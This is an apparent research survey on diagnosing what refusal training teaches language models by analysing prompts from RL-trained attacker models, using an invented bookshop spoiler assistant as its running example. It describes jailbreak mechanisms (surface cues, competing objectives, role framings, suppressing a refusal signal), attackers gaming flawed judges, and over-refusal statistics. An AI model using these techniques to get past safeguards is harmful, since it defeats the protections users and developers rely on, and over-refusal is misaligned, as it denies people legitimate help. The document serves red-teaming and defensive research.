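# Using learned attacker models to diagnose what refusal training taught a language model

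## Refusal training, learned attackers and three meanings of "shallow"

Refusal training is fine-tuning meant to make a language model decline harmful requests or give only safe, limited answers to them. Developers apply it after pretraining, the phase in which a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus and absorbs information that could help someone do harm. A refusal-trained model explains how to repot a houseplant but declines to explain how to poison a neighbor. It is easy to confirm both behaviors by asking, but harder to establish the rule behind them. The model may decline because of what an answer would make possible, or because of a surface cue, a feature of wording or format that affects refusal but does not determine whether the request is harmful.

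One proposed way to find surface cues is to train a second language model to get past the refusals and then study the prompts it produces. AI companies already use such attacker models to discover failures and generate training data. Diagnosis is more demanding because the prompts must reveal something about the rule the first model learned.

### How developers teach refusal

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. Developers pair harmful prompts with polite refusals, mix the pairs into a larger set of ordinary prompts and answers, and train the model to reproduce the responses word by word. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, used only 1,000 refusals alongside 20,000 ordinary examples to train two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The trained models refused more than 90% of harmful prompts, but also more than 20% of harmless prompts that resembled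 harmful ones. This error, called over-refusal, rose along with correct refusals as training went on.

In preference training, the model writes its own replies, human raters or another model judge them, and training makes the preferred ones more likely. For a harmful prompt, the preferred reply is usually a refusal. Other forms of reinforcement learning replace the raters with an automatic reward, such as a rule that checks whether the reply contains harmful content.

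Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so developers can also train them with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about a written policy. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) describes the steps. Each training prompt has a label for its safety category, and each category has a policy. A strong reasoning model receives the prompt and the policy, then writes a chain of thought and an answer. The developers delete the policy from the example, filter the results with a reward model, and fine-tune on what remains, so that the trained model has to recall the relevant policy. A round of reinforcement learning often follows. Anthropic also trains on a written document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which is much broader and describes the values and behavior the company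 intends its model Claude to have.

OpenAI has since moved away from a plain choice between complying and refusing. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the training behind GPT-5, which begins with reasoning over a policy and then uses the reward

r = h × s,

where h is the helpfulness of the reply and s its safety, each between 0 and 1. A clearly unsafe reply has s = 0 and earns nothing, however helpful it is. A curt refusal is safe but scores low on h. A general answer that leaves out the dangerous detail can beat both, and so can a refusal that offers a useful alternative. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) the primary metric for difficult conversations is accordingly the rate of safe completions, and the company measures over-refusal beside it.

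### Why many rules fit the same examples

All of these methods score the model's replies to its training prompts. Two rules that produce equally good replies to those prompts get the same score, even if they would produce different replies to every other prompt.

Suppose a bookshop wants its chat assistant to help customers without giving away how novels end. The owner collects several hundred spoiler requests, pairs each with a polite refusal, and fine-tunes the assistant on them along with ordinary questions about books. Every spoiler request contains the word "ending", and none of the ordinary questions does. The assistant could learn to refuse when an answer would reveal the plot, as the owner intended, or it could learn to refuse when the prompt contains "ending". Both rules fit the training data equally well, so the difference shows only later, when customers ask other kinds of questions.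 An assistant that learned the second rule would tell a customer who the murderer turns out to be, and would refuse to say which Spanish verbs have an irregular ending.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, built models similar to this assistant. They took 256 harmful training prompts and wrote replies that explained the danger without any stock refusal phrase. In five variants of this dataset, they added a stock phrase only where the prompt contained one chosen word ("drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot"), which changed about 51 replies per variant. They then tested the models on 50 harmless prompts per word. The model trained with stock refusals on "shoot" prompts answered 72% of the harmless "shoot" prompts, against 88% for the model trained without stock refusals, while its results for "kill" and "steal" barely changed. Some of the differences are tiny (three prompts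 out of 50 for "kill"), and compliance on "money" prompts fell in all five variants. Still, for each of the five words, the model trained to attach the stock refusal to that word complied least often.

The same study shows that a test on harmful prompts may reveal little about the rule a model has learned. Two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one trained on explanations alone and the other on the same explanations with a stock refusal in front, each complied with 2% of the harmful prompts in one standard benchmark. But the first version answered 71% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, while the second answered 39%.

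Lu and colleagues offer a mechanism. When a developer trains a model to give reply y to prompt x, the probability of y after some other prompt x′ changes as well, roughly in proportion to a similarity between the prompts:

ΔP(y | x′) ∝ K(x′, x).

K measures how similarly training on each of the two prompts changes the model's weights. Lu and colleagues found that K stayed high between harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes throughout refusal training, so teaching the model to refuse the harmful prompts also made it more likely to refuse the harmless ones. Ordinary wording in harmful prompts can have the same effect. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) removed the harmful part of harmful training prompts and kept the rest, such as a phrase asking for help or a mention of making a video. A Llama 3 model refused 3.6% of these prompts before refusal training and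 71% after training on refusals mixed with ordinary answers. The rate fell to 45% when the researchers rephrased the prompts to be less like the originals.

A model's earlier training also influences which rule it adopts. In an experiment by Anthropic, models first learned different written specifications and then received identical fine-tuning on cheese preferences. Afterward, each model showed the values of its own specification on unrelated subjects, including art, transportation and political opinions.

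Reasoning about a policy reduces the problem but does not remove it. OpenAI's o3 learned to refuse by deliberative alignment, yet Yuan and colleagues show that it fully answered a request for technical facts about pyrotechnics when it was phrased as an engineering calculation, and refused a request for the same facts when it was phrased as a plain how-to question. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite error in another policy-trained model, which refused a harmless prompt because it contained the word "weed". These single cases do not establish how often such errors occur, but they show that a chain of thought about policy can itself start from a surface cue.

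### Attacker, target and judge

The three-part procedure for automated attacks goes back to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), which looked for offensive replies from a chatbot. An attacker model writes a prompt x. The target, which is the model under test, writes a reply y. A judge, which may be another model or a simple rule, gives the pair a score r(x, y) for how badly the target failed. A learned attacker is one that developers have trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to raise the average score. The model they start from, here called the starting attacker, already tends to phrase prompts in certain ways.

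In the bookshop, the target is the assistant, and the judge is a program that checks whether each reply gave the plot away by comparing it with a plot summary. At first the attacker's prompts ask for endings directly, and it gets no reward. Some prompts happen to mention the last chapter or the murderer instead. These succeed, so training makes similar prompts more common. As an illustration, suppose the log eventually holds 1,000 prompts, 400 of which obtained a spoiler. The word "ending" appears in none of those 400 but in 570 of the 600 failures. This log of prompts and replies, including the failures, is the attack sample, which the audit uses as its data.

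Current attackers are far larger. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an OpenAI attacker that started from GPT-5.5 and received about as much reinforcement learning compute as the company's recent production models. It focuses mainly on prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else, but part of its training is on breaking refusals. In that part, the judge uses a rubric to measure how close the target's reply comes to a maximally harmful answer.

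### The audit as an argument

To conclude from the bookshop log that the assistant learned to react to the word "ending", we need four premises: (1) the attacker found real failures; (2) the successful prompts share features that the unsuccessful ones mostly lack; (3) those features cause the failures; and (4) they show what refusal training taught the target. Each premise can be false even if the ones before it are true.

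Whether the reported failures are real depends largely on the judge. An attacker could paste the final page of a novel into its prompt and ask for a translation, and the program would then report a spoiler although the customer had learned nothing new. Wallace and colleagues reject attacks whose prompts already contain the forbidden content or do not resemble a plausible conversation. Judges also miss failures. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examines a dataset for training safety classifiers in which all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labeled "unharmful". A classifier trained on such data can learn to treat apologies as a sign of safety, and may pass a reply that apologizes and then names the murderer.

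Features that an attacker's prompts share may reflect the attacker more than the target. Perez and colleagues' most aggressive attacker drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". It had found one pattern that worked and kept using it. The 78% figure doesn't show how many other patterns would have worked, or whether the word itself mattered.

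The log alone doesn't establish causation. If the attacker became more polite during the same part of training in which it stopped using the word "ending", politeness would explain the log equally well. Distinguishing the two explanations requires comparing prompts that differ in only one respect.

The step from cause to training is the easiest to overlook. A feature can cause failures for reasons unrelated to refusal training. For example, very long prompts can make the model lose track of all its instructions, including those about safety. The failure may also be earlier behavior that refusal training didn't change. Pathmanathan and Huang compared models before and after deliberative alignment and found that the trained model's unsafe replies were the ones closest to the original model, in both word probabilities and internal activations. An auditor therefore needs to take the same measurements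 on the model from before refusal training. If the bookshop assistant had already been evasive about the word "ending" before the owner fine-tuned it, the fine-tuning would not be to blame.

### Three meanings of "shallow"

Researchers who call refusal training shallow may mean different things. Refusal is shallow in input if it depends more on surface cues than on what the user is asking. It is shallow in output if training mainly changed the first few words of the reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) uses the term in this sense. Refusal is shallow in representation if it depends on one or a few easily suppressed internal components, such as a single direction in the model's activations. Three invented versions of the bookshop assistant show that these properties can occur separately.

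Suppose the word-matching assistant described earlier, which declines whenever it reads "ending", is shallow only in input. If someone writes the first sentence of a spoiler for it, it stops and declines, and so many of its components detect the word that disabling a few of them changes nothing.

The opening-line assistant recognizes a request for a spoiler in any wording, and it also spreads the work over many components. But its training covered only the opening apology. If a reply begins any other way, the assistant goes on to reveal the plot through to the end. The fault is in its output, so studying the vocabulary of requests would not reveal it.

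The single-switch assistant also understands what customers want and will stop halfway through a reply that is heading for a spoiler, but its refusals all depend on one internal signal. If an engineer turns that signal down, the assistant still recognizes a spoiler request but grants it. Real models can similarly comply with harmful requests while retaining the information that distinguishes them from harmless ones. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports on three code-writing models that became overwhelmingly compliant after fine-tuning on harmful examples. Simple classifiers reading the models' late layers could still separate harmful from harmless requests, scoring above 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers fitted a new classifier to each model, so the result shows that the information survived, but not that the original refusal mechanism did.

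The distinction matters for reading an attack sample because a learned attacker can act on the target only through prompts, so all three weaknesses appear in the log as wording. A phrase may succeed because it avoids a word that triggers refusal, because it leads the reply to open with something other than an apology, or because it happens to weaken the internal signal. An auditor who looks only at the text would be inclined to classify all three as surface cues.

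### Two hypotheses from 2023

Before researchers called refusal training "shallow", *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations for why it fails. The first is competing objectives. Developers train one model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict, so that refusing would mean disobeying an otherwise innocent instruction. The second is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so the model may understand a request in an unusual format but never have learned to refuse it.

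Wei and colleagues tested the idea by designing attacks based on the two principles. Against GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, these attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the prompts tried, including all 32 in a set drawn from the developers' own safety testing. They also ran an early version of the comparison that an audit needs, keeping the form of one conflicting set of instructions but reversing its meaning. GPT-4 then gave no forbidden answers, so the attack's success depended on what the instructions said.

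Those models are long out of date, but mismatched generalization still describes some recent results. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Both responded safely every time the harmful request was stated explicitly, but less reliably when they had to piece it together from fragments. Over-refusal rose from 1.6% to 41.2% in one version and 36.4% in the other, as one would expect if training had strengthened the response to explicit signs of harm more than the recognition of harm.

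Mismatched generalization is close to shallowness in input but not identical, because reliance on a surface cue is only one reason refusal may fail to extend to new wording. Competing objectives are more distinct, since a model can interpret a request correctly and still comply because its training favors obeying over refusing.

### What an auditor does with a positive finding

Suppose the argument holds for the bookshop and the assistant does react to the word "ending". Adding only the successful attacks to the training data, each with a refusal, could make matters worse. The assistant might learn to refuse questions containing "murderer" too, and start turning away customers who want a murder mystery. With a diagnosis, the owner knows to also include harmless questions that contain "ending", with proper answers, and spoiler requests that avoid the word, with refusals.

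Xue and colleagues tried the half of this remedy that concerns harmless prompts, using their cleaned-up prompts as examples of what to answer. When about 22,000 general-purpose examples were used to balance the refusals, their Llama 3 model refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems. With 248 matched examples instead, it refused 1%. On a set of everyday user questions, refusals fell from 57% to 21%, still well above the 5% before refusal training. However, the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark rose from 1.4% to 8.0%.

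The remedy depends on which kind of shallowness the auditor has found. An assistant whose refusals depend on the opening line of its reply needs training examples in which a reply starts badly and recovers. Training it on new vocabulary would not help. *HARC* (2026) addresses the third kind by training models so that their internal signals for harmfulness and refusal move together. Until retraining is complete, a developer can pass the finding to the people who run the other safeguards. OpenAI, for example, uses classifiers and offline misuse detection in addition to the refusals trained into its models.

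Then the attacks have to be run again, preferably by a different attacker. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that one class of prompt injection, which an early version of the attacker discovered, succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model trained on GPT-Red's attacks. OpenAI also checked for over-refusal, because a model that refuses everything would pass any such test. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacker that had contributed nothing to training. A model that had only memorized one attacker's style should do visibly worse on that half.

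## What the attacker's training makes its prompts represent

How often a phrase occurs in the attack sample depends on the target's weaknesses, the attacker's tendencies and the judge's errors. For the usual kind of attacker training, a short formula describes how these combine. An auditor can in principle use it to correct for the attacker's initial tendencies, but not for the judge's errors.

### The optimum of KL-penalized training

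Let π₀(x) be the probability that the starting attacker writes prompt x, π(x) the probability that the attacker in training writes it, and r(x) the average score that the judge gives the target's replies to x. An attacker that only had to raise its average score could end up repeating one successful prompt, or writing text that no customer would type. Developers therefore usually subtract a KL penalty, which charges the attacker for moving away from its starting distribution. Training then maximizes

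J(π) = Σ π(x) r(x) − β Σ π(x) log[π(x)/π₀(x)].

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when both attackers have the same probability of writing each prompt, and it grows as their probabilities become more different. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this difference.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible solution in a few lines. The probabilities have to sum to 1, so the derivation adds a multiplier λ for that constraint and sets the derivative with respect to each π(x) to zero:

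r(x) − β(log[π(x)/π₀(x)] + 1) + λ = 0.

Solving for π(x) gives

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. The trained attacker's probability is thus its starting probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the starting model as a prior and the exponential factor as evidence that updates it.

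Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turn the formula around to get the reward:

r(x) = β log[π*(x)/π₀(x)] + β log Z.

The last term is the same for every prompt, so the log ratio of trained to starting probability recovers the reward up to a constant. An auditor with access to both versions of the attacker can compute this ratio for any logged prompt.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards have the same optimum if they differ only by a constant. If a second target failed 10 percentage points more often than the first on every prompt, a fully trained attacker would produce each prompt with the same frequency against both. Frequencies can therefore show which prompts work better than others, but not how vulnerable the target is overall. The constant may also differ between tasks, so if the developers assign the attacker a topic for each prompt,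 the auditor should compare log ratios only within a topic.

### Three framings in the bookshop

Suppose the bookshop's attacker uses three framings for its spoiler requests, with invented numbers throughout. It poses as a parent checking whether a novel is suitable in 50% of its starting prompts, as the host of a book club in 10%, and as someone buying a gift in 40%. The assistant gives the plot away to 20% of the parents, 80% of the hosts and 10% of the gift buyers. Every prompt within a framing has the same chance of success.

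With β = 0.2, the exponential factors are e¹ ≈ 2.7 for parents, e⁴ ≈ 54.6 for hosts and e^0.5 ≈ 1.6 for gift buyers. Multiplying these by the starting shares and dividing by the total gives trained shares of 18, 73 and 9%. To recover the rewards, the auditor multiplies the log ratio of each trained share to its starting share by β, which gives −0.2, 0.4 and −0.3. Each value is the true success rate minus 0.4, so the differences between framings are exactly right.

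A framing's raw share of the log can understate or overstate how well it works. With a heavy penalty (β = 1), the shares are 48, 17 and 35%, and the most effective framing is the rarest. With a light penalty (β = 0.05), book-club hosts make up more than 99.9% of the sample, so an auditor would have no reason to suspect that the assistant also complies with one in five prompts framed as coming from a parent.

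### Where the formula fails

The formula describes a finished training run, but real runs usually stop earlier. For example, in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) trained all their attackers for as long as the fastest one took to average a reward above 0.9 for ten epochs in a row. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), idealized learning from reward alone changes the log ratio between two outcomes in proportion to the difference in their rewards. An unfinished run would then still rank the framings correctly and get only the scale wrong. Real training is noisier than that, so small differences in log ratio are unreliable.

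Unexplored prompts are a bigger problem. The formula gives every prompt its proper weight, but an attacker can learn only from prompts it has tried. If the starting attacker used some framing once in a million prompts, a run of 40,000 would probably never include it, however well it worked, so its absence from the log would not be evidence about the target.

The formula also applies to individual prompts, but auditors mostly want to compare framings, and rewards can vary within a framing. A framing's trained share depends on the average of exp(r/β) over its prompts, and a few high-reward prompts can dominate that average. Suppose each bookshop prompt either always works or never does, while the three success rates stay the same. At β = 0.2, the trained shares become 46, 36 and 19%, instead of 18, 73 and 9%. Inferring rewards from these shares would put parents 0.27 behind hosts, when the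 real gap is 0.6.

As β shrinks further in this version of the example, the shares approach 45, 36 and 18%. An auditor could get the same shares without training, by collecting prompts from the starting attacker and keeping the successful ones. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that this filtered sample is the limit for any pass-or-fail reward. So under a very light penalty, identical success rates can lead either to a sample of only book-club hosts or to one in which parents are the largest group, depending on whether the target's replies to the same prompt vary.

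If the log includes failures, an auditor can avoid some of these difficulties by dividing each framing's successes by its attempts. This directly estimates the success rate, but it gives no estimate for framings the attacker never tried and a very imprecise one for those it soon abandoned. The auditor can also run a few thousand prompts from the starting attacker against the same target, which takes little compute. The results show which habits the attacker had before training and fill in success rates for framings that training removed.

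### Mode collapse

Mode collapse is an attacker's narrowing to one or a few styles of prompt, as in the bookshop at β = 0.05. It is tempting to blame poor exploration or unstable training, but GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the objective itself often asks for it. Their argument follows from dividing the formula for one prompt by the formula for another:

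π*(a)/π*(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) × exp[(r(a) − r(b))/β].

When β is small, small differences in reward become large differences in frequency. Hong and colleagues set β to 0.001. At the optimum for that value, if one prompt's reward were 0.01 higher than another's, its frequency relative to the other's would increase by a factor of about 22,000.

When two prompts earn the same reward, however, training does not change their relative frequency. If another framing worked exactly as well as the book club but the starting attacker used it a hundred times less often, it would remain a hundred times rarer at every value of β, however weak the penalty. Differences in frequency among equally successful prompts therefore reflect only how often the starting attacker used them.

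This is compatible with the proof in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof guarantees only that every option the starting model could produce keeps a probability above zero. At β = 0.05, the bookshop's gift buyers keep a probability of about 0.0003%, so someone reading 10,000 prompts would most likely never see one.

Real attackers can collapse further than the formula implies, because a network of limited size may be unable to represent the ideal distribution. Dymetman gives an example with five possible outputs, three of which succeed. One candidate model keeps the successful outputs close to their starting proportions but fails 7% of the time. Another puts 88% of its probability on a single output and fails 2% of the time. When β is small enough, the second scores higher on the training objective despite losing nearly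 all the variety.

The experimental evidence is consistent with this, but it comes from few runs. In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, 2026), two of three attackers trained without a KL penalty fell to near-zero entropy, meaning their next word was almost completely predictable. An attacker's success also depends on chance. Hong and colleagues trained one conventional attacker against GPT-3.5 four times, changing only the random seed. Each run used 120,000 prompts, and the four runs found 11, 39, 69 and 8,395 distinct prompts that drew a reply scored above 0.9 for toxicity. An auditor who saw only the first run might conclude that GPT-3.5 had a single peculiar weakness.

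### What other objectives would put in the sample

The table shows the sample the bookshop's auditor would collect under several alternatives to a KL penalty. Every row uses the same assistant and the original version of the example, in which every prompt within a framing has the same chance of success.

| How the auditor obtains the sample | Parents | Book-club hosts | Gift buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
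| Starting attacker, all prompts | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Starting attacker, successful prompts only | 45% | 36% | 18% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.2 | 18% | 73% | 9% |
| Reward alone | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Sampling in proportion to reward | 18% | 73% | 9% |

*Illustrative numbers, rounded. The two trained rows before the last assume complete training and exploration.*

The second row needs no training, so it avoids mode collapse. Perez and colleagues used this method before they trained anything. They collected half a million questions from an untrained attacker, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew offensive replies. The method becomes impractical when the target refuses nearly everything, and its results still fully reflect the attacker's habits.

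The frequency with which an attacker produces each prompt is least informative when the attacker was trained on reward alone. If several prompts always succeed, the attacker earns the maximum score whether it repeats one or uses them all, so the outcome depends on which success it happened to reinforce first. Korbak and colleagues point out that better exploration would not solve this, because even an attacker that had tried every possible prompt would gain nothing by varying the ones it uses.

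Novelty bonuses reward the attacker for writing something new. Hong and colleagues compared each prompt's word sequences and a numerical representation of its meaning with those of all earlier prompts, and gave higher rewards to less similar prompts. They also added a bonus for randomness. Against Vicuna-7B, a chatbot from 2023, this attacker found around 50,000 distinct prompts whose replies scored above 0.9, while the attackers without the novelty bonus found around 500. Such a sample is better for discovering how many kinds of prompt work but worse for ranking them, because a prompt becomes less rewarding each time the attacker writes something like it, and an effective framing may become rare because the attacker has already used it.

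The extra variety can also expose failures unrelated to refusal. The attacker sometimes sent Dolly, another early chatbot, unfinished sentences, and Dolly continued the text instead of treating it as an instruction. An auditor of refusal training should record this weakness separately.

Training can also make frequency proportional to reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* does this by dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that common outcomes receive less reward. The bookshop's shares are then the same as with β = 0.2, but only by coincidence. If the starting attacker had posed as a book-club host in only 1% of its prompts and as a parent in 59%, hosts would make up 19% of the KL-penalized sample but still 73% of the proportional one. Proportional sampling is attractive for an audit because the auditor can read the shares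 directly as relative success rates. However, the auditor must first define the outcomes. If each individual prompt counts as one outcome, a framing with many possible wordings gets a larger share than an equally effective framing with few. Adding a KL penalty to this method also makes the shares depend on the starting attacker's habits again.

GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of good but initially unlikely outputs until all good outputs are equally probable. In an audit, this would make rare framings visible, but the auditor could no longer tell from frequency whether a framing barely passes the threshold for "good" or nearly always works.

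### When separate runs converge

When separately trained attackers end up with the same kind of prompt, the similarity seems to be evidence about the target. Burzyński and colleagues report such a case. They trained the attacker with a curriculum that starts with versions of the target that refuse less often, moves to harder versions as the attacker improves, and ends with the original. Across runs and subjects, the successful prompts they inspected often gave the target the role of an expert or a teacher.

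The target may refuse less when it is cast in such a role. But every run also started from the same attacker model, a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen, and GX-Chen and colleagues show that training doesn't change the attacker's preferences among equally successful prompts. If that model already tends to write about experts and teachers, separate runs will converge on those roles even if they don't make the target refuse less. The judge may also have contributed, since it gave higher scores to more detailed answers, and people expect detail from experts and teachers.

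In a successful run that Burzyński and colleagues followed from stage to stage, the prompts changed from openly adversarial scenarios to academic ones as the target's refusals returned, which suggests that the target influenced them. The attacker's starting model and the judge stayed the same throughout, so neither can easily explain the change by itself. The prompts requested detailed technical answers at every stage, as expected if the judge was responsible for those requests. However, this is a single run, and the attacker had also had more training by the later stages.

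If training ran to completion, the early stages of the curriculum would not affect the final attacker, because the optimum depends only on the starting attacker and the final target. In an unfinished run, the attacker may still use patterns it learned against a weakened target, even if they no longer help. An auditor should therefore save prompts from every stage and retest the early ones on the original model.

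More runs with the same attacker would not show whether a framing is specific to the target or a habit of the attacker, and even an attacker as large as OpenAI's GPT-Red has habits. The auditor would first check how often the attacker used expert and teaching roles before this training, then train an attacker from a different model family against the same target, and finally train the original attacker against a different target. A framing is more likely to be specific to the target if different attackers find it against that target but not others, and more likely to be a habit if one attacker uses it against different targets.

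Agreement between attackers would still be weaker evidence than it looks, because models from different companies learn from much of the same text. Burzyński and colleagues note that people had already used similar role-based prompts, so several attackers could have learned the idea from the same human examples. Agreement also would not show that the role itself causes the failure; testing that requires controlled rewriting of the prompts.

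### Instructions are part of the starting attacker

The prompts an attacker writes depend on its instructions as well as its weights. Perez and colleagues asked their attacker to continue a list of questions to ask someone. During reinforcement learning, they also gave a fixed penalty to any text without a question mark, so their sample consists of questions. An auditor who saw that every successful prompt was a question could mistake this effect of the researchers' design for a weakness of the target.

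*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such choices matter. The researchers first reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, in which people or models try to provoke harmful behavior, and found that the instructions varied along thirteen dimensions. In some exercises, participants were asked only to make the model behave badly, while in others they were given one area of risk and a detailed taxonomy.

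The researchers then took instructions from five real exercises and rewrote them for three domains of harm, each described at three levels of detail. They gave all 45 versions to the same attacker model and ran its prompts against five targets, for 22,500 attacks in total. The attacker revised its prompts by trial and error but received no reinforcement learning, so the results show how instructions influence the attacker before any training.

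Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they did not. With explicit definitions of harm, the success rate was 15.1%, compared with 18.7% without them. Medium-length instructions did worse than both shorter and longer ones. These three comparisons are less secure than they appear because each of the five original texts either had or lacked examples, and either had or lacked definitions, so any other difference between the texts could be responsible.

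The effect of naming a risk is better supported, because the researchers varied it deliberately. More specific instructions lowered success for harms to people's autonomy, from 19.2% to 15.3%. For psychological harm, success fell from 20.7% to 16.0% at the middle level of detail and rose to 22.7% at the highest. In the statistical model, a typical change of harm domain shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, close to the 1.31 for a typical change of target.

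An auditor should therefore log the attacker's instructions alongside its prompts. Feffer and colleagues conclude that the coverage of a red-teaming exercise is largely a design decision, and that the exercise cannot certify the absence of harms that nobody asked the attacker to look for. Training the attacker does not remove this limit. A KL penalty keeps the attacker close to the distribution that its instructions helped create, and a framing that those instructions made very unlikely may never achieve the first success it needs for training to reinforce it.

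### When the attacker learns the judge's mistakes

The reward r(x) in the formula is the judge's score, whether or not the judge is right. Suppose many of the bookshop's gift buyers make the translation request that fooled the judge earlier. The judge scores this framing at 80% success when the true rate is 10%. At β = 0.2, gift buyers then make up 76% of the trained attacker's prompts, and most of the log reflects a flaw in the judge.

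Something similar happened when Hong and colleagues used their novelty-seeking attacker against Llama 2, a chatbot with extensive safety training. They report 196 prompts that drew replies a classifier labeled toxic. One prompt was a question about how to find out whether the user's cat was a good friend. The reply was a polite objection that cats cannot be friends with humans because they are not sentient, and the classifier gave it a toxicity probability of 0.99. Another reply, to a question about how many dogs can be in a litter, included the objection that dogs cannot produce offspring, and scored 0.67.

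The replies are absurd but harmless. Many deny that some group has an ability or quality, which is a common form of hateful statement. The classifier was trained on a dataset of implicit hate speech, so it may have reacted to that form even when the group was cats. The attacker only needed to find questions that led Llama 2 to make such denials.

In this sample, Llama 2 told users that sensible questions made no sense, which resembles over-refusal more than the toxicity that the label suggests. Its instructions had asked it to explain what was wrong with incoherent questions, and it seems to have applied them far too widely. An auditor who trusted the scores would tell the developers to fix toxic language, when the more obvious fault was that the model rejected harmless questions.

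In a small trial in the same study, 16 people made a total of 100 attempts to provoke Llama 2, and none got a reply that scored above 0.5. Hong and colleagues saw this as a sign that automated attacks are strong. Another explanation is that the people were trying to get toxic replies, while the attacker was trained to get high scores and had thousands of chances to learn where the two differ.

Checking one classifier against others may not expose the problem. In a related experiment on Dolly, the scores of the classifier used as judge correlated at 0.95 and 0.92 with those of two other classifiers. But GPT-4 agreed with the judge on only about three quarters of the replies, and in most of the disagreements, only the judge labeled the reply toxic. Both labeled 23.6% of the replies toxic, and the judge alone labeled another 20.9%. GPT-4 therefore rejected nearly half of the attacks that the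 judge had counted as successful.

Researchers rarely say what they mean by success, which is part of the difficulty. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming. Only five developed their own definition of harmfulness, and 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition from earlier work or left the decision to the judging model.

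The researchers applied eight evaluators from the literature to the same 1,040 replies from two Llama models. Depending on the evaluator and the model, the attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. The evaluators also disagreed about which model was more vulnerable. With one evaluator, the rate was 4.4% for the older model and 1.9% for the newer one. With another, it was 3.5% and 7.7%. Labels from a single human annotator showed little difference between the models. The first evaluator had missed many false news stories and reviews, and the second had flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs.

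These replies came from a fixed set of attacks, so no attacker had learned from the evaluators' errors. Training an attacker would probably widen the disagreements. An attacker rewarded by the first evaluator would get little reward for asking for false news, so the target would appear from the log to handle such requests well. An attacker rewarded by the second could succeed by getting the target to refuse in words that the evaluator counts as a successful attack.

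Better judges reduce the problem but have not removed it. When Burzyński and colleagues had other recent models rescore a sample of their results, any two judges agreed on 78% to 90% of the pass-or-fail verdicts. Two runs of the same judge agreed on 93%, so some of the disagreement is random. The rest appears to arise because some judges check more closely than others whether an answer is technically correct.

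Before looking for patterns in the prompts, an auditor should rescore the log with a judge that was not used in the training, preferably one that applies a different criterion. Somebody also has to read the replies on which the judges disagree, because keeping only the unanimous failures could discard most of the successful attacks. Wan and colleagues' eight evaluators agreed unanimously on 928 of 1,040 replies, nearly all of them rejections. The other 112 included 39 of the 48 replies that the human annotator had marked as successful attacks.

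## From a set of attacks to candidate features

After rescoring, the auditor has a log of prompts with more trustworthy verdicts, but no explanation of them. The auditor next turns the log into a list of candidate features, each with a name and a rule for deciding whether a prompt has it. "Thanks the assistant before asking" is a better feature than "sounds friendly", which is so vague that two readers would apply it differently. The auditor can count the prompts with this more specific feature, and an experimenter can later add the thanks to one prompt and remove it from another.

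### Why the failures matter

Suppose the bookshop's attacker writes 1,000 prompts, and 800 of them thank the assistant first.

| | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks the assistant first | 160 | 640 | 20% |
| Does not | 40 | 160 | 20% |

*Illustrative numbers.*

Thanks appear in 80% of the 200 successes and 80% of the failures because the attacker habitually includes them, and prompts without thanks succeed just as often. An auditor who read only the successes might wrongly conclude that the assistant gives in to politeness.

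Reading only the successes can also hide a strong feature. If 20 of the 1,000 prompts ask about the sequel and 16 of those succeed, the sequel comes up in just 8% of the successes, even though prompts about it succeed 80% of the time, four times the average.

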